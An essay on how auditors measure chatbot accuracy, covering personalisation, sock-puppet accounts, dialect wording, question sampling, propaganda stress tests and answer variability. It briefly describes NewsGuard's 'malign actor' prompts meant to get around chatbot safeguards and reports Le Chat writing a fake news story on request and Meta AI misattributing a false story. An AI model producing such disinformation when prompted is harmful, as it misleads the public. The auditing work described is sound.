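The 2026 comparison left out personalisation. A year earlier, Wang, Ho and Koyejo had included it by asking people to use their own accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The participants logged in, pasted 13 prepared prompts into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. These calls were stateless, meaning that the model received only the prompt.

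Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or haircuts, and on all nine, real users received more varied answers than the stateless calls did. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the stateless answers and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% of the answers real users received.

Recommendations have no right answer, and only two of the 13 prompts tested knowledge, both with multiple-choice questions in college medicine. On one of them, real users collectively received all four options, including some that the stateless calls never produced. This shows that a real account can receive a wrong answer that an API test misses. But the researchers picked both questions by hand because the API's answers to them already varied, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary factual questions. For a question like "What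 is the capital of France?", it may never happen.

For a larger test of knowledge, Wang, Ho and Koyejo used sock puppets, putting 514 academic questions to each model as ten simulated users. In one version, they placed an earlier conversation before each simulated user's question, drawn at random from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In another, they gave the model a short description of the person asking. Scores varied more among the simulated users than among repeated stateless runs, and Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any stateless run. The spread was similar to the 3.7 points that separated first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

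On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave simulated users with a conversation history an answer that was absent from ten stateless runs. Ten more stateless runs would also have produced some new answers by chance. The 23% includes such answers, and without a second set of stateless runs for comparison, we can't tell how many.

Personalisation probably doesn't explain all of the difference between real users and stateless calls. The participants differed from the API in their memories and instructions, but they also used the website, which has its own system prompt and routing. The 2026 study found a gap between website and API even with memory off. Each participant also supplied only one answer per question, with no equivalent of a twin account to show how much answers vary by chance. An experiment could separate these effects by having every participant ask each question twice in the normal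 way and twice with memory off. Robertson and colleagues did part of this for search by opening a normal and an incognito window side by side.

Using real users also limits how many questions an audit can ask. In the pilot, people dropped out when the survey got longer, which is why there were only 13 prompts. Wang and colleagues asked each system well over a thousand questions, five times each, but always as the same sort of user. At present, an auditor has to choose between asking many questions and including many kinds of people.

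### Writing like a real user

A sock puppet with a realistic account can still ask questions in a way that no real user would. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) discuss this in terms of ecological and substantive validity. An audit has ecological validity if its findings carry over to real use, and substantive validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

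Their example of a failure of substantive validity is a set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had "translated" into standard American English. Earlier researchers had used these pairs to test language models for bias against the dialect. But the crowdworkers had also spelled out abbreviations and contractions and, in more than 10% of the pairs, removed swear words. If a model responds differently to the two versions of a tweet, the reason may be the swearing rather than the dialect. The tweets also have low ecological validity, because they were written for other people to read, not to get something from a chatbot.

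Harvey and colleagues then audited Rufus, the shopping chatbot in Amazon's app. They started from example questions that Amazon had published and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five other varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions in lower case, without punctuation and with typing errors, which gave a total of 720 prompts. They entered the prompts by hand from a new account and cleared the chat history after each one.

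Rufus was wrong for 6 of 108 prompts phrased like "Is this jacket machine washable?" but for 25 of 36 phrased like "This jacket machine washable?", which is normal grammar in African American and Singaporean English. In the second case, it usually searched for other jackets even though the answer was on the product page. An audit written entirely in textbook English would have missed this difference, so auditors have to choose how a sock puppet writes as deliberately as they choose its location. Harvey and colleagues stress that the results concern text and not people, since a program that drops the verb "to be" is not a speaker of the dialect.

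Because manual work is slow, the researchers also built a copy of Rufus, using GPT-4o mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online as Amazon's. The copy and the original agreed in more than 90% of cases on whether to express uncertainty or ask for clarification. If both rarely did so, much of that agreement would be due to chance. More importantly for an accuracy audit, the copy had no access to Amazon's product data, so the researchers couldn't use it to check whether answers were correct. Such a copy is of little use when the facts come from a source the auditor can't copy.

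### Sock puppets run by AI agents

A language model can produce months of natural conversation, which scripts can't easily do. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tested sock puppets run by language models on the social network X. They wrote 14 personas, descriptions of invented people based on US census data and a survey of political types. An AI agent played each persona, reading the posts that X showed to its account and deciding whether to like a post, follow the author, read the replies or move on. In total, 1,120 of these accounts saw more than 200,000 posts in the weeks after the US election of November 2024.

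The design solves a problem that troubles both real users and scripted ones. Older people differ from younger ones in their stated age and also in what they click on, so it is hard to tell which of the two a platform responds to. Morosini and colleagues gave each persona 80 accounts with identical instructions, and changed only the age, gender or location that some of the accounts displayed. For a persona with behaviour π and two displayed traits *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub>, the effect is

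Δ<sub>π</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>) = E[*Y* | *s*<sub>1</sub>, π] − E[*Y* | *s*<sub>0</sub>, π]

where *Y* is the outcome, such as the share of political posts, and E stands for its average over many accounts. This is the subtraction from the search audits again, with behaviour held constant as well.

Across all personas combined, the displayed traits had hardly any effect. Within individual personas they sometimes had an effect, but in opposite directions for different personas. About twice as many of these effects were statistically significant as chance would produce, so roughly half of the significant ones are probably false positives, and the experiment doesn't show which.

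The agent introduces a new source of error because it may not behave like the person it simulates. Morosini and colleagues expect such biases to cancel out, because the accounts they compare share the same agent. This works if the bias adds the same amount to each account's results, but not if the platform responds to the biased behaviour itself. For example, an agent that likes far more political posts than any human would may lead X to show it a feed that no human has. An effect of age within that feed would be real but irrelevant to real users. Similarly, Harvey and colleagues warn against using language models to imitate dialects, since the models exaggerate and tend to write the way outsiders imagine a group speaks.

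The method could help with the problem that auditors test clean accounts, which few real users have, although X is not a chatbot and nobody grades its feed as right or wrong. An agent could chat with ChatGPT for a month as a Polish pensioner to fill the account's memory, and the auditor could then ask the test questions. The agent should not write those questions, because if their wording changed from run to run, nobody could tell whether the memory or the wording had changed the answer. Jarin and colleagues did part of this by preparing their personas' conversations in advance. Auditors should also save the full conversations so that others can judge how realistic the simulated pensioner was.

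### Rate caps and terms of service

Chatbot interfaces limit how many messages a user can send before having to wait. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions in any three hours and paused for two hours whenever they got a warning from a site to slow down, partly to avoid burdening the companies. At that pace, a modest audit of 400 questions in three languages with five runs each, or 6,000 prompts, takes 120 hours of uninterrupted collection for one chatbot, and in practice more than those five days.

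A company may well update its model over five days, so it is better to ask each question in all languages at the same time, even if that makes the software more complicated.

Terms of service that ban automation are a separate obstacle, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can stop others from repeating an audit. Their tool comes with guidance to respect rate limits, terms and laws. Typing the questions by hand avoids the ban on automation but limits an audit to hundreds of prompts instead of tens of thousands. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus this way and believe that they broke none of Amazon's terms.

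US law is still unclear on whether researchers may violate terms of service. Morosini and colleagues had a law clinic check their project, and they cite Sandvig's court case as having allowed such violations for research purposes. That is a generous reading, since the ruling concerned fictitious accounts on employment sites and companies can still sue over their terms.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

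European law may soon give researchers a right to some of the data. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a "very large online search engine". About 159 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search function in an average month between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so auditors could not yet rely on these duties in early December 2026.

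*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for researchers to get data. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by the authorities request data to study systemic risks, such as those to elections or public health. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on the interface. AlgorithmWatch is already using the first route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

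The first route seems well suited to an audit that looks for wrong answers in several languages to questions about voting. The second route may yield less from a chatbot than from a social network, because most of a chatbot's answers appear in private conversations rather than on public pages.

It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The act defines a search engine by its ability to search the web, and ChatGPT, which the Commission calls a "hybrid service", often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but the Commission has not decided this. If it decides that the chat function doesn't count, researchers might get data only on the answers that ChatGPT based on a web search.

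Auditors would still need sock puppets even if the company supplied data. Wang and colleagues refer to research on Meta's and TikTok's data access under the same act, which suggests that the data a company hands over may not match what users see on the screen. An auditor would have to check by asking some of the questions on the website. OpenAI could help most by supplying information that sock puppets cannot collect: how many users have memory switched on, which model variants answered which requests, and when each variant changed. Wang, Ho and Koyejo similarly ask companies for anonymised or synthetic user profiles that resemble the real ones, so that researchers can base their simulated users on data instead of guesswork.

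## Which questions should be put to the chatbot?

A chatbot may get 95% of one set of questions right and 50% of another, so an accuracy score means little until we know where the questions came from. Query sampling is how auditors choose questions from all those people could ask. Search auditors have tried several methods, and each favours some kinds of question over others.

### How search auditors chose their queries

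The simplest method is for researchers to write the list of questions themselves. For *Search media and elections*, researchers searched Google every day for every candidate for US federal office in 2018 and collected more than 4 million links. A list like this is easy to defend and reuse because anyone can look up who is running.

But few voters search for a candidate's name alone. For *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections*, Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine (2020) asked US voters shortly before the same elections what they had searched for or would search for. The 392 voters supplied 2,526 phrases, of which only 391 named a candidate. About half of those added something to the name, as in "Bredeson stance on healthcare", so a list of bare names would have covered about 8% of the phrases. Voters also wanted to know who was running, who was ahead in the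 polls and where to vote.

Auditors can find queries closer to real searches by using autocomplete, the suggestions a search engine offers as someone types, because it draws on what other people have searched for. In *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, Haak and Schaer (2022) started with the names of 55 German politicians. They entered each name in Google, then the name followed by each letter from a to z, and saved up to ten suggestions each time. They then entered every suggestion as a new query, repeating this down to eight levels, and collected 21,407 suggestions. Some were off topic. The name of Volker Wissing, then the transport minister, led to "wissing", which is also a place, and most suggestions for the former minister Gerd Müller were about the footballer.

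Autocomplete favours whatever is already popular. Haak and Schaer collected 800 different suggestions for Olaf Scholz, the chancellor at the time, and 48 for Andreas Bovenschulte, the mayor of Bremen. If every suggestion counts once, Scholz has nearly 17 times as much influence on the result as Bovenschulte. Search companies also remove suggestions they consider harmful, so auditors who rely on autocomplete can miss queries that lead to false claims. The suggestions are also sensitive to small changes in wording. In 2019, Mustafaraj and colleagues found that "who is running" and "who's running" had only one suggestion in common.

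Google also publishes lists of searches that are currently popular or rising fast. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, took 55,393 queries from these lists over 40 days in March and April 2026. They ran each one to see whether Google put an AI Overview, its machine-written summary, above the results. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, 9.5% of the others and 13.7% overall, which implies that only about 8% of the trending queries were phrased as questions. Trend data also favours recent events, such as last night's football match. A stable fact such as Austria's voting age will turn up only around an election, if at all.

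Asking people for their queries avoids some of these distortions but introduces others. People may not search the way they say they do, and their answers depend on what the researchers ask. Only 135 of the 392 voters mentioned a candidate at first, but 192 did after a further prompt. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, went further by naming a Senate candidate before asking for five search terms. This let them compare how liberals and conservatives search for the same politician, but it can't show how often people search for politicians at all.

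### Accuracy in ordinary use

When people ask how accurate a chatbot is, they usually mean the chance that it will answer correctly when somebody asks it a factual question. Over all the questions people ask, that is

*A* = Σ<sub>q</sub> *u<sub>q</sub>* × *a<sub>q</sub>*

where *u<sub>q</sub>* is question *q*'s share of use and *a<sub>q</sub>* is the chance of a right answer to it. It is the same kind of weighted average as the one for types of user, with questions in place of people.

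Suppose that 90% of use consists of easy questions, which chatbot A gets right 95% of the time, and 10% consists of hard ones, which it gets right half the time. Its accuracy in use is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. Auditors who draw half their questions from each group will measure its accuracy on each group correctly but report 72.5% overall, because they weight the two groups equally instead of by their share of use.

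The wrong proportions can also reverse a ranking:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy in use (90:10) | Audit score (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Chatbot B | 92% | 70% | 89.8% | 81.0% |

The public gets slightly more right answers from A, but the audit puts B well ahead.

Auditors still have good reason to include extra hard questions. Chatbot A makes more than half of its mistakes on them, and a set of 100 questions drawn in proportion to use would contain only ten. Auditors can draw half the questions from each group, then give the hard-question score a weight of 10% and the other score 90%, which brings A's accuracy back to 90.5%. To do this, they need to know what share of use each group makes up. If hard questions make up 20% of use instead of 10%, A's accuracy is 86%.

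The formula also counts every question equally, even though a wrong voter registration deadline can keep someone from voting and a wrong film release date hardly matters. An auditor may prefer to weight questions by the harm a wrong answer would do, as long as nobody mistakes the result for the share of right answers that users get.

### Why prompts are harder to sample

Even a long list of the most common prompts would cover little of what people ask a chatbot. Search queries are short, yet 84% of the voters' phrases, which averaged 3.2 words, appeared only once. A prompt can be a whole paragraph with a pasted letter underneath, so there are far more ways to write one.

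The meaning of a prompt can also depend on earlier messages. "And what about my husband?" is a factual question if the previous message was about voting rights for foreign residents, but it can't be answered on its own. Auditors who use only self-contained questions leave out follow-ups like this, which a chatbot may well get wrong more often because it first has to work out what the user means.

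There is also no public equivalent of Google Trends that shows what people are currently asking chatbots. Logs of real conversations can fill part of the gap. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and published about a million of these conversations. An auditor can sample such a collection at random, keep the conversations that contain a factual question and write a reference answer for each. These prompts retain the spelling mistakes, context and odd phrasing that researchers rarely manage to invent.

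Conversation logs have their own biases. People who use a chatbot on a researcher's website, knowing they are being recorded, are probably more technically minded than the average user and less likely to ask about personal matters such as a rash. Logged questions can go out of date: one from 2023 about "the current chancellor" has a different answer today, so the auditor has to update the reference answer or drop the question. A log may also contain too few prompts in a smaller language to sample from.

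Chatbot companies can see all their users' prompts but publish only summaries. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to sort a large sample of ChatGPT messages by purpose. By the middle of 2025, 24% were requests for information, up from 14% a year earlier. Such figures show how much people use chatbots to answer factual questions, but the categories are too broad to weight an audit's questions, because "seeking information" includes asking for both the capital of France and the side effects of a rare drug.

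An auditor could combine the two sources by taking prompts from a public log and weighting them to match the mix of topics in a company's report. This corrects for a log with too many programming questions, but it doesn't help if the log's health questions are easier than the ones people ask in private. Other auditors avoid logs and write questions from the day's news, or collect them from an audience, as the European Broadcasting Union did.

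### How much does the wording matter?

A chatbot may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, so the chance *a<sub>q</sub>* is itself an average:

*a<sub>q</sub>* = Σ<sub>v</sub> *p<sub>v</sub>* × *a<sub>q,v</sub>*

Here *p<sub>v</sub>* is the share of people who ask question *q* in wording *v*, and *a<sub>q,v</sub>* is the chance that the chatbot answers that wording correctly. An auditor who tests only one wording of each question measures a single term of the sum.

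Search engines even out some differences in wording. Trielli and Diakopoulos found that liberals and conservatives used different terms for the same candidates, but Google showed both groups largely the same sources. Auditors can't assume that chatbots will do the same, since the shopping chatbot Rufus had trouble with questions that lacked the word "is". A general chatbot is probably less likely to mistake a question for a product search, though, so the effect may be unusually large in Rufus.

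At least some questions are worth writing in several versions, including careless ones, to find out whether wording matters. But three versions of one question give less information about overall accuracy than three different questions, because a chatbot that lacks the relevant fact will probably get all three versions wrong. With 300 prompts, an auditor who wants an overall accuracy figure will usually learn more from 300 different questions than from 100 questions in three versions each.

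Rewording a question can also change what it assumes. "Did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" and "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" are about the same event, but the second contains the false premise that Ukraine bombed it, so the chatbot has to contradict the user to answer correctly.

### Thirty questions about propaganda

The second monastery question comes from a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites and catalogues false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) compares chatbots with search engines on the same questions, which few audits do.

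NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives and its fact-checks of them. Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread the narratives since December 2025. In one, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. For each narrative, the researchers wrote two questions in English, a neutral one that asked whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had.

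In mid-July, NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them in Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex. It saved the first page of results from each engine and any AI summary from the first three. (Yandex rarely produced one.)

To grade a chatbot's answer or a summary, NPR asked three things about it:

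- Did it open with an accurate yes or no, or, for a leading question, by challenging the premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the claim or its sources at any point?
- Did it reach the right conclusion in the end?

An answer counted as a debunk if it scored three yeses and as a complete failure if it scored three noes. Answers with a mix of yeses and noes were rated "muddled". Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, but added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

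A page of search results has no conclusion to grade, so NPR instead counted a page as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the false claim uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the false claim at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages (15%). Nearly a fifth of the chatbots' answers fell between debunking the claim and not challenging it at all, and a reader might or might not have learned the truth from them.

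The 62 AI summaries did worse than both the chatbots and the search links. They debunked most of the false narratives, but a smaller share than the chatbots did, and they failed to challenge the claims more often than the search links did. Google showed a summary for all but three questions and usually debunked the claim, while Bing showed one for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk it. DuckDuckGo fell between the two on both measures.

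The rule for search pages was generous, because a page could pass with a single sound link near the bottom, even if every link above it was false. A chatbot could also stay out of the count of 12 with a late caveat like Meta AI's, so it is hard to say whether search engines or chatbots gained more from lenient scoring. A quarter of the search pages came from Yandex, so the average for the four engines may not describe Google, which far more people use. The 300 answers and pages concern only 15 stories, so a few stories that several search engines handled badly could account for much of the gap.

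The choice of narratives may have helped the chatbots, because NewsGuard had already checked every one of them and a chatbot with web search could look for a published rebuttal. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which language models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had. NPR's figures are probably too optimistic for rumours that nobody has checked yet.

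NPR also recorded only the chatbots' first replies. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. The results therefore reflect what users see if they stop after one reply, and nobody outside the companies knows how many users do that.

### Are such questions too rare to matter?

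Google rejected the method. Its spokesperson told NPR that many of the failed responses still offered useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and not representative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism.

Google had raised a similar objection to a very different set of questions. For The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions developed by OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google changed the model. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, a Google spokesperson said the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

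The objection is correct about overall accuracy. If one factual question in 10,000 concerns a new piece of state propaganda, a chatbot that got all of those questions wrong would lose only 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy. NPR's test can't show how often Google or ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use, so 7% and 15% are not everyday error rates.

But NPR was running a stress test, which measures how often a system fails under a strain the tester has chosen. Car makers likewise crash cars into walls, although few drivers ever hit one. A strain that is rare for each user can still affect many people. If a service answers a billion factual questions a day and one in 10,000 involves such a strain, that makes 100,000 questions. A failure rate of 7% would then leave about 7,000 people a day with unchallenged propaganda.

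Nearly any single query is rare, because most of the voters' search phrases appeared only once in the collection. The useful figure would be the share of all questions that contain or ask about a false claim in the news. Google could calculate that share from its records. Outsiders can only choose questions in a way that is harder to dismiss, as Xu and colleagues did by taking theirs from Google's list of trending searches.

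Stress tests have another limit, which the companies didn't raise. A chatbot that does better under one kind of stress may not do better in ordinary use, as chatbots A and B showed. Questions can also become less useful once a company has seen them. After NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing's summaries failed, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses too. Repeating the test with the same 30 questions would measure these repairs along with any general improvement, so it is wise to keep part of a question set secret.

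### Neutral, leading and malicious prompts

NPR used two of the three types of prompt in NewsGuard's regular audits. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* defines them by the kind of user they imitate. An "innocent user" asks about a claim neutrally. A leading prompt asks for more details about the claim as if it were true. A "malign actor" wants the chatbot to produce misinformation, such as a news story that presents the claim as fact, and may include instructions to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard usually tests each chatbot on ten false claims, with one prompt of each type per claim, for a total of 30 prompts. Its analysts grade every answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

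Neutral, leading and malicious prompts produce very different results. In *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, Blachez (2026) tested the French company's chatbot on ten false claims about the war in Iran. In English, it repeated the falsehood in response to one of the ten neutral prompts, six of the leading ones and eight of the malicious ones. The headline figure of 50% was the average of these three rates.

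That average gives each type of prompt a weight of one third, which is very unlikely to match how people use Le Chat. If 90% of the prompts about such claims were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, Le Chat would repeat the falsehood about 15% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests mostly on ten neutral prompts, and one failure in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

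NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts as "real-world use cases", since some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe and others to manufacture propaganda. The voter survey gives some support to the claim about confirming beliefs. Mustafaraj and colleagues classed 31% of the search phrases as biased, and 69% of the voters had supplied at least one biased phrase. But their definition covered any sign of a preference, including "will Beto win", which assumes nothing false. The survey shows that people's searches reflect their opinions, but it didn't measure how often those searches contain false premises.

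Malicious prompts don't belong in an accuracy score. When Blachez asked for a breaking news story about Iran shooting down an American F-15, Le Chat wrote one for a user who already knew the story was false. This is a serious failure of Le Chat's safeguards, but it doesn't tell us whether someone who wants the truth will get it. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, and this figure has the same problem. If malicious prompts make up a third of the test, a company can lower the figure by refusing more requests for fake news stories, without correcting any facts.

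## How many times must the same question be asked?

Search auditors run identical accounts side by side to measure how much results vary by chance, and then subtract that variation. A chatbot auditor can do the same to isolate the effect of a factor such as the user's location. But when the aim is to measure accuracy, the random variation is part of the result. If two people in Vienna ask how old they must be to vote, and the chatbot happens to tell one "16" and the other "18", the second person has received a wrong answer.

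An accuracy score doesn't show how consistently a chatbot answers the same question. Suppose two chatbots both score 70%. The first always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong, while the second has a 70% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked. An auditor who asks each question once can't tell them apart. Everybody who asks the first chatbot one of the hard questions gets a wrong answer, however many times they ask. With the second, three in ten users get a wrong answer to any given question, but someone who asks three times and goes with the majority will be right 78% of the time.

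### Four people and 28 questions about Ukraine

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) was an early audit designed to measure this variation. In October 2023 the researchers tested three chatbots that could search the web: Perplexity, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot). They wrote 28 questions in English about Russian propaganda claims on the war in Ukraine, such as "Did Ukraine commit genocide in Donbas?" Three of the researchers, specialists in Russian disinformation, agreed on a reference answer to each question, called the expert baseline. Most of these baselines, listed in an appendix, are a plain yes or no, but some needed more judgement. For example, the researchers accepted any figure from 120,000 to 240,000 for the number of Russian soldiers killed by August 2023.

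Four people then typed every question into every chatbot, producing 336 answers. They started a new chat for each question, worked at around the same time and used the University of Bern's network to minimize differences in chat history, date and location. Two coders graded the answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Following the study's codebook, they graded answers that were missing, irrelevant or in another language as "no response".

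Bard agreed fully with the baseline in 73% of its answers, Perplexity in 64% and Bing Chat in 56%. The researchers write that the other answers "essentially propagate false information", which is too strong, because five of the 336 answers were non-responses and others were partially correct. For example, an answer about when the war began counted as partially correct if it gave 2014 and 2022 as two separate events.

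The researchers measured variation by counting the questions on which two runs of the same chatbot received different grades. Two of the Perplexity runs differed on only 3% of the questions (one out of 28), while two of the Bing Chat runs differed on 53% (15 questions). One Bard run rejected the claim of genocide in Donbas, while another treated it as a realistic possibility. But all three chatbots consistently denied that Nazis rule Ukraine and that Ukraine had made up the Bucha massacre.

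The 53% figure is the highest among 18 pairs of runs (six for each chatbot), so it doesn't describe a typical pair. It also counts a change from "correct" to "partially correct" as a full disagreement. Some of the variation may come from the coders, whose agreement on accuracy was good but not perfect (Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The researchers also say they couldn't completely rule out personalisation. Even so, the genocide answers show that two people could ask the same chatbot the same question and come away with opposite ideas about a serious accusation.

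### Are newer chatbots more consistent?

The models behind all three chatbots have since been replaced, and newer evidence suggests less variation. When Wang and colleagues asked factual questions through the interface, two runs disagreed between 6% and 19% of the time, depending on the system. But they graded answers only as right or wrong, and the chatbots answered without web search, so it is hard to say how much of the drop in variation is real.

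Web search can make a chatbot's answers more or less consistent. When Encarnación and colleagues enabled it on ChatGPT's website, the share of questions with inconsistent answers rose from 14.7% to 21.2% on their test of social bias but fell from 12.3% to 8.4% on their safety test.

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of repeats on a single task. The researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business research was true or false. With GPT-5 mini, in 2025, 80% of the answers matched the published findings. ChatGPT was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and its answers varied on the other 13.2%.

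Cicek and colleagues call this consistency poor because ChatGPT misjudged more than a quarter of the hypotheses at least once. But it misjudged about half of those every time, which is consistent. It tended to call any hypothesis true, and it correctly judged only 16.4% of those that the research had not supported. The task also resembles forecasting more than looking up a fact, so the percentages may not apply to questions like the one about the voting age.

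The average hardly moved in the meantime, with between 78% and 81% of the answers right in each of the ten rounds. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found the same stability on exam questions about a method of managing software projects, where the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 percentage points. With hundreds of questions, changes from right to wrong largely cancel changes from wrong to right. A stable score is therefore weak evidence that individual users get the same answer.

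Longer answers need a different measure of consistency, and some measures miss factual differences. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked each of its questions about bird flu 30 times and used software to score how similar in meaning each pair of answers was. Two paragraphs that differ only in a date or a dose could get a high score. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) used software that checks whether one answer supports or contradicts another. Over ten runs of 270 prompts from real users, it classed between 89.6% (Qwen 3) and 97.4% (Llama 4) of the prompts as consistently answered. The threshold was lenient, since a prompt passed if its answers were on average more likely to support each other than not. Two answers from Claude 4.7 about the secure web protocol HTTPS both got at least 9 for quality, although one said that HTTPS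 guarantees two things and the other said that it guarantees only encryption.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

An auditor with access to the API can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, but the words' scores can still differ slightly between two identical requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces these differences to the way servers add up numbers.

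Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A chatbot's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. If two candidate words have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

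Researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found variation at temperature zero in the final answers as well as in the wording.

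When the researchers made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later reduced the overhead to about 34%. An auditor can use this method on a model running on their own machines, but can't make OpenAI or Google adopt it.

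Even if setting the temperature to zero made an API perfectly repeatable, an auditor couldn't use it to measure how accurate the chatbot is for the public, because ordinary users can't change the temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example of the bias, using true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between one third and 100%. At the normal temperature, its average accuracy is 67%. At zero, it is always right on questions where that chance was above one half and always wrong on the others, so its accuracy rises to 75%.

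### More questions or more runs?

Once we accept that answers vary, we have to decide how to spend a limited number of prompts. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that the chatbot answers question *i* correctly. Chance then enters an accuracy score in two ways:

- Another set of questions might have been easier or harder. The variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* between questions, *B*, measures how much they differ.
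- Another run of the same question might have gone differently. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of a single run is *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). Its average over all questions is the variance within questions, *W*.

Averaging *k* independent runs of a question divides the second part by *k*, so the question's average score has a variance of *B* + *W*/*k*. Averaging over *n* independently chosen questions divides everything by *n*:

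Var(mean accuracy) = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

The square root of this variance is the standard error. In about 95% of audits, the measured accuracy will be within two standard errors of the true accuracy. Miller uses the same formula for tests of language models.

Suppose *B* is 0.12 and *W* is 0.09. Their sum, 0.21, is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer from a chatbot with 70% accuracy (0.7 × 0.3).

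| Design | Prompts sent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 28 questions, asked once | 28 | 8.7 points |
| 28 questions, asked four times | 112 | 7.1 points |
| 28 questions, asked 20 times | 560 | 6.7 points |
| 112 questions, asked once | 112 | 4.3 points |

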